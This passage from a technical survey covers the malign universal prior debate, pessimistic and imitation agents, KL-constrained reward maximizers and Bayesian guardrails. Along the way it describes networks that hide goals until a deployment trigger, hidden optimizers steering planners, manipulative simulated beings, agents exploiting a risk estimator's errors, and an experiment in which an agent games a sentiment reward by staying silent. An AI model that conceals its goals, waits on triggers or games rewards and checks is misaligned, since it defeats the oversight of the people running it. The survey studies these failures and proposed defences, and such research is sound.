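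Both programs also have to specify which important sequence is ours, so those bits cancel out. By these figures, the honest program has 2⁶⁶ times the weight of the manipulative one. Cohen later lowered the 40-bit estimate to 25, which still leaves a factor of 2⁵¹. But he gave wide ranges, such as 18 to 100 bits for the honest program. If that program needed 100 bits and every step of the manipulative one needed only the minimum in its range, 47 bits in total, the manipulative program would have 2⁵³ times the weight of the honest one. Cohen considered the ranges fairly correlated, so this combination is less likely than the separate ranges suggest.

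Christiano thought Cohen was comparing the wrong programs, because the manipulative program doesn't have to describe the beings at all. It could search many universes for a pattern that advanced beings can produce on purpose, such as the record of the highest-energy events, and print that. He thought it extremely likely that some such pattern is easier to specify than "data behind an important decision". If Cohen's figure of 20 bits for the beings' two decisions is right, the pattern would have to take fewer than 10 bits to specify for the manipulative program to have more prior weight. Christiano considered 20 bits too many, since that implies only one civilization in a million would try. Using a pattern that rarely occurs unless somebody makes it deliberately would also remove the need for most of those bits.

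Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about what counts as a sensible plan for the beings. Christiano noted that a civilization with only a 1% chance of trying to influence the prior loses just 7 bits. Cohen replied that a sensible agent does not pursue a goal because of a coin toss. If the story needs a few extra bits at every step to make the beings do something unreasonable, their goals explain little of what the program prints, and a direct description of the output should be shorter.

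### The Cartesian demon

Cohen and Hutter develop this reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which *AI Magazine* published in November 2025. They call Christiano's version of the worry the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' thought that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. They compare three explanations of a set of human actions:

- The data come from a particular place on Earth.
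- The data come from a random important and exploitable world, which happens to be Earth, and from a particular place on it.
- Intelligent beings are broadcasting data from a random important and exploitable world, which happens to be Earth, and from a particular place on it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor should prefer an explanation without manipulative beings to an otherwise identical one with them. Besides being intelligent, the beings would have to be willing to attempt a project that would take a lot of resources and probably fail, without ever being able to check whether it had worked.

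The paper calls it a mistake to think that the information needed to locate the data gives manipulative models an advantage, because simulators who pick a random place on a random world also have to pick the right one. This answers the comparison with a plain description of Earth only if an honest program can narrow down the candidates with as little information as the simulators need. Christiano denies that it can in his reply about engineered patterns. Cohen and Hutter write that he seemed to accept their point about location in 2021, but that they struggled to get clarity on it in later conversations.

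They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own world. This is close to the argument Kosoy withdrew, and it has the same weakness. A predictor's prior can favor a hypothesis because of how it penalizes bridge rules, and people don't have to share that prior.

For the imitator, Cohen and Hutter do not have to be right by a wide margin. Kosoy's rule would still be usable with a ratio of 1,000, which is a 10-bit lead for the manipulative models, but a 100-bit lead would make the rule useless. The paper gives no numerical estimate to help decide between these cases.

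Besides Krueger's argument about optimal behavior, the paper answers four others:

- **A part that directs attention.** Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part which chooses might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect the running computation. A model in which they affect nothing else is simpler and fits all its experience.
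- **A part that plans.** Yudkowsky also argued that imitating human planning requires the ability to plan. The reply is that computing a plan does not carry it out. A plan to send emails has no effect until something sends them.
- **A story that comes true.** Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author would not know how to do this, so an imitation of the author's text would not contain a working plan.
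- **A network that hides its goals.** *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a neural network that behaves well in training so as to pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hidden planner which always approves the correct imitation contributes nothing to accuracy. Training should therefore wear it away or replace it with a fixed "yes". They admit that this is not a knockdown argument and that it depends on the network's architecture.

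One can also object to the paper's opening argument, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, because no human has had the opportunity. We therefore cannot infer from history what a person would do with it. Cohen and Hutter rely partly on a separate claim, that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had that opportunity.

### The debate since 2024

Some sceptics doubt that manipulation works at all. nostalgebraist writes in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that the argument never made sense to them. One objection in the wider debate is that the simulators must understand their target well enough to control it while using much less computing power than the target. Defenders answer that such gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Without such a gap,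 M would be close to zero and the ratio would not matter.

abramdemski, in *Malign Prior Arguments*, keeps a list of posts on the subject, last updated in February 2026. The newest of the ten posts are Wyeth's and one by David Matolcsi, whose title presents the claim as a special case of a simpler argument.

A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests studying the question without assuming infinite computing power. One can give equal weight to all programs up to a certain length and stop each after a fixed running time. The resulting predictor is computable and keeps a limited form of the main guarantees, with a bound on its number of mistakes relative to any sufficiently short and fast program. Simulated beings would have to fit within the same limits, so the cut-offs could lower M, but they could also lower T if the true model is slower than the manipulative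 models.

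## Do the guarantees survive in algorithms that can be run?

Limits on program length and running time make a universal predictor computable, but not practical. To build something that runs, designers would have to approximate four things that the proofs treat as exact:

| The proofs assume | A real program has | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The true model is in the class | Models that are all slightly wrong | A better-fitting rival can take the best model's weight |
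| Exact posterior weights | Estimates for the models it has found | It may rank a dangerous model above a benign one |
| Exact maximization | A search through some of the plans | The search method decides which plans get a score |
| A complete top set | A handful of trained models | A missing model cannot lower any plan's value |

### The cost of an exact calculation

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that follows their definition of the pessimistic agent closely. It cannot compute exact weights, because that would mean adding up infinitely many terms, but it can still identify the top set:

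1. It goes through the models in order of prior weight and multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to the history.
2. It allows for the possibility that every model it has not yet checked predicted the history perfectly.
3. It stops once the models it has checked would make up the top set even in that case.

Suppose the history contains 1,000 random bits that no model could have predicted. Even the true model gives that history a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the algorithm has to keep checking models until the unchecked ones together have less prior weight than that. Under a universal prior, this means checking far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models.

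Planning also takes a huge amount of computation. With γ at 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm looks 459 steps ahead. If each step allows two actions, each with four possible results, it has to evaluate more than 10⁴¹⁴ possible futures. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when its model class is very simple. They hope approximations will preserve its properties in practice, "or perhaps even in theory".

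### When every model is slightly wrong

The safety theorems for the pessimistic agent and the imitator use the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rises on average. A model that is only approximately true does not have this property.

Suppose a sensor reads 1 in 70% of steps. An honest but approximate model predicts 80%, while a manipulative model predicts the correct 70% and has otherwise been equally accurate so far. The manipulative model gains about 0.04 bits of log-odds over the honest one per step. If the two start with equal weight, the honest model's share falls below 5 × 10⁻⁹ after about 680 steps, and it may then drop out of the top set. Without the honest model, the agent may overrate plans that the manipulative model scores highly.

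Protection against an unprecedented event E can survive even if the agent lacks the true model. Cohen and Hutter's proof tracks only μ_E, the version of the true model that predicts zero reward after E, but a small change to the argument removes this dependence. Under a prior based on program length, every model has such a counterpart, and adding the check for E lengthens each program by about the same number of bits. If the check takes 20 bits, the counterparts together have about a millionth of the weight for as long as E has not happened. A top set that leaves out only five billionths of the weight must therefore contain at least one counterpart, which is enough to give any plan that causes E now a value of zero. The agent still has to find a counterpart for this to work.

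The imitator has no such substitute. Its guarantee requires that it never be more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action, and this can fail if no plausible model is exactly right.

### A world that contains the agent

A more basic reason the true model may be missing from the class is that a complete model of the world would have to contain itself. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen proposes modeling only what lies outside the computer, provided the computer's boundary stays intact.

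Such a model still has to cover a world far larger than the computer, and the original problem can return if another company runs an agent of the same design whose decisions affect what the first agent observes. An exact model of the outside world must then compute the second agent's decisions, which that agent reaches by going through many models in the class. If the class has a fixed time limit, a single model may not have enough time to do this, and the class then doesn't contain the true model.

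The outside world might also react to the computer's heat or power use, which depends on the calculations inside. A model that leaves those calculations out would then give slightly wrong probabilities, even though nobody had broken through the walls.

### Errors in the weights and the top set

BoMAI's guarantee can fail if a program makes small errors in estimating the models' prior weights. Suppose the memory penalty favors a benign model by 10 bits over a dangerous one that fits the data equally well. A program whose estimate of their relative prior weight is off by 20 bits may rank the dangerous model first, and no amount of data will reverse the ranking. Ordinary neural-network training does not estimate this penalty.

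The pessimistic agent is most vulnerable to gaps in its top set. Suppose designers replace the top set with 100 models drawn at random according to their weights, and counterparts that check for E have a millionth of the total weight. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about 0.01%, and a 50% chance would require about 700,000 draws. If search misses every such model, pessimism gives no special protection against E, even if the agent is cautious about everything else.

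A method that searches for accurate models is unlikely to find a counterpart, because the counterpart is longer than the original and fits the data no better. Designers could add one by hand for any event they can describe, but Cohen and Hutter wanted to protect people from events that nobody had thought to describe.

Inexact planning does less harm to this theorem. If the planner overlooks the best plan but correctly evaluates the one it chooses, the agent loses some reward but still avoids E. Overlooking the least favorable model is more dangerous because the planner then overestimates a plan's value.

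### How search can let an optimizer in

As defined, BoMAI searches every policy for the episode. With ten texts of 1,000 eight-bit characters each, there are already 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of texts. In the 2019 discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen expected practical versions to use something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising branches and skips most of the others. He said researchers would have to check whether such approximations break benignity, but left that work for later. If they did, he thought the most plausible cause would be "a new attack surface for optimization daemons" (an older name for hidden optimizers).

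A trained network that suggests plans can steer the planner's choice. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the network proposes ten of them for the planner to score. If the network has a goal of its own, it can propose ten plans that serve that goal, and the planner will choose one of them. This can happen even when all the world models are correct, in which case updating by Bayes' rule doesn't help because there are no false predictions to penalize.

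In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compares training a neural network to searching for a single most probable world model. He expects efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. A rule that requires running enough models to outvote the manipulative ones could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by M/T, the ratio of the manipulative models' prior weight to the true model's.

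Kosoy suggested starting several training runs from different random points, or adding noise, to approximate the leading models. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, more so as they get larger. An agent that asks for help only when its networks disagree will not ask if they all make the same mistake.

Kosoy also proposed training a predictor on a huge variety of artificial worlds. The predictor would score zero for abstaining, more than zero for an accurate prediction and less than zero for a badly wrong one. If the real world resembles a random draw from the same collection, then good behavior in n artificial worlds should reduce the chance of failure in the real one to roughly 1/n. Hubinger objected that a useful system needs real-world data, which would reveal that training was over. The system might wait for news that somebody had factored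 a particular 2,048-bit number before misbehaving. Kosoy answered that if the real world is just another draw, a predictor cannot recognize it. They did not agree on whether a predictor trained mainly on artificial worlds could compete with other systems.

### A reward maximizer tied to an imitator

Developers of language models already use an approximate restraint. They train a model to predict text, then train it further with rewards while limiting how far the resulting agent drifts from the original predictor. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the predictor's, averaged over the agent's behavior. With a limit of 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per conversation, the agent can reliably do something that the predictor would do only about once in 22,000 conversations.

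*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that this restraint can fail if the predictor is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Once a simple unprecedented event E has happened, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible value, as the imitator's own world model estimates it, that stays close to the imitator. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any model of the trusted people and add an instruction to pursue the agent's reward once E has happened.
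2. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the new model has at least about 2^−Δ times the old one's prior weight.
3. Both models fit the training data equally well, because E never happened there, so the ratio stays the same.
4. After E, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a share of at least about 2^−Δ, and following that policy costs the agent at most about Δ bits.

The length Δ covers a description of E, the reward, a small search program and a number the program uses to identify a good enough policy. Δ does not depend on how long the agent runs. If Δ is 100 bits, the total penalty is about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens.

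Like μ_E, this construction is an ordinary model modified to behave differently after an event that has not happened yet. The improbable modified model makes a pessimistic agent more cautious, but it can loosen the constraint on a reward maximizer that is meant to stay close to a mixture.

More training data helps very little. As the history grows, the description length of the simplest event that has yet to happen increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

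The paper also reports an experiment in which the language model Mixtral served as both the predictor and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher, and a separate model rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. It used most of its budget on the first few silent replies, after which staying silent used little more of it. With 10 nats, it attempted the same with moderate success.

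GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations, and rated the original predictor's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent. These results support the claim that a small budget can switch a predictor to simple, unhuman behavior. They do not show that the best ways of earning reward are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to whether it is optimal. The evidence also comes from only three agents at each budget, not counting one 10-nat agent the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

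The proposed remedy replaces the mixture with the conservative imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If the true model of the trusted person is plausible, that probability is never higher than the person's own. Any policy that stays within a budget measured against the imitator then also stays within the same budget measured against the person, and an action the person would never take exceeds any finite budget. Sometimes no policy fits the budget, so the agent must be able to stop and ask for help.

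Nobody has a tractable version of this imitator. The paper describes a group of networks as a possible step, but expresses reluctance to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. A further problem is that language models normally give every token a nonzero probability. If the lowest estimate among five networks is 10⁻⁸ for an action the person would never take, taking that action uses about 18 nats, so an agent with a limit of 20 nats can still take it.

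### A guardrail made of cautious theories

A system that checks another agent's actions could use the same kind of caution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives the example of a committee whose members all have plausible theories, one of which is correct. Their average estimate of the risk of harm may be too low if the correct member is in the minority, but the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

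The main theorem selects plausible theories by the same rule as the imitator, with the same cut-off α. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most the highest estimate from any plausible theory at every step. A guardrail can therefore reject every action whose highest estimate is above a chosen threshold.

A simpler version of the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. If one theory has 90% of the weight and predicts a 1% risk, and another has 10% and predicts a 50% risk, the guardrail uses 50%. This version is valid only when there is enough data and the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which they are not when an agent changes its behavior as it learns.

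The researchers tested both in a game with ten possible actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward. If the reward at any step was too high, the game "exploded" and ended, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting.

With α close to 0, the main guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1 because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate. The hidden list had only 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at the start, so a 99% guarantee requires an α below about 10⁻⁵, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious.

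This test shows the trade-off between caution and usefulness. It doesn't show whether the guarantee survives approximation, because the true theory was among the 1,024 and a computer can weigh them all. The paper notes that finding all the plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior. It also raises the problem of how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the risk. If the network wrongly approved only one dangerous plan in a million, an agent that tried ten million dangerous plans would still find about ten that passed.

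### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of both papers, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a predictor that has no preferences about the world. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

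The predictor could serve as a guardrail in a larger safety system. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and another part of the system compares them with safety thresholds. The training data keep claims separate from facts. If a company says its product is safe, the predictor learns that the company said so, and has to estimate the product's safety from all the evidence.

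Unlike the proofs for the earlier agents, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) directly addresses how training selects a predictor. One of its theorems bounds the probability that training selects a dangerous predictor, using quantities that the paper argues should be small in practice. The paper says that several of these quantities still need to be measured or bounded more tightly, and that work remains on approximating the posterior efficiently and developing safety cases for agents built on the predictor. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and covers one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

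In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with agency occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. But accurate predictors also occupy a tiny part of that space, and training finds them. The argument therefore needs a reason why training would not favor predictors with agency. LawZero's method is meant to provide one by making the training signal independent of a prediction's effects on the world.

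According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio has since extended the design to agents and believes it would keep its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and worry that it might arrive too late to matter.

### Approximations of AIXI

In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation of AIXI that learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search and computes an exact Bayes mixture, but only over models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols. This class of models is too small for the pessimistic agent's theorem because none of them can detect an event visible only in a longer history, such as a running total of waste reaching 1,000 litres.

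Neural networks might approximate a richer class. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* cites 2024 work in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to acquire a preference for short programs. Such a network outputs one blended prediction, but the pessimistic agent and the imitator need each model's separate prediction, because blending hides the disagreement the agent uses to decide when to be careful. Even an approximation that preserves every deferral decision can fail, as in Suwandi's example.

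### What carries over

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent, imitator and guardrail remain theorems for a program that can list all its models and compute their weights, as in the 1,024-theory game. They also hold under some kinds of error. If a program can estimate each weight to within a factor of ten, it can lower the usual cut-off to a tenth of its value. It may then keep too many models and become more cautious, but the true one will still be among them. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help if the program's search never finds the true model.

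Researchers have to test each of the designs' ideas separately in neural networks. In MONA, short horizons can remove the incentive for multi-step hacking without Bayesian learning. Asking for help when a group of networks disagrees, and basing guardrails on the highest plausible risk, might also prevent many ordinary errors. The value of these methods depends on whether the networks make different mistakes, which researchers can measure on known failures but not on the unprecedented ones that matter most.

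The guarantee that BoMAI eventually becomes benign does not carry over to current training methods. Its proof requires the most probable model under a particular memory penalty, and gradient descent is not known to find that model or apply that penalty. The pessimistic agent's protection against events that nobody has described does not carry over either, because a handful of trained networks might not include any model that predicts disaster after such an event.
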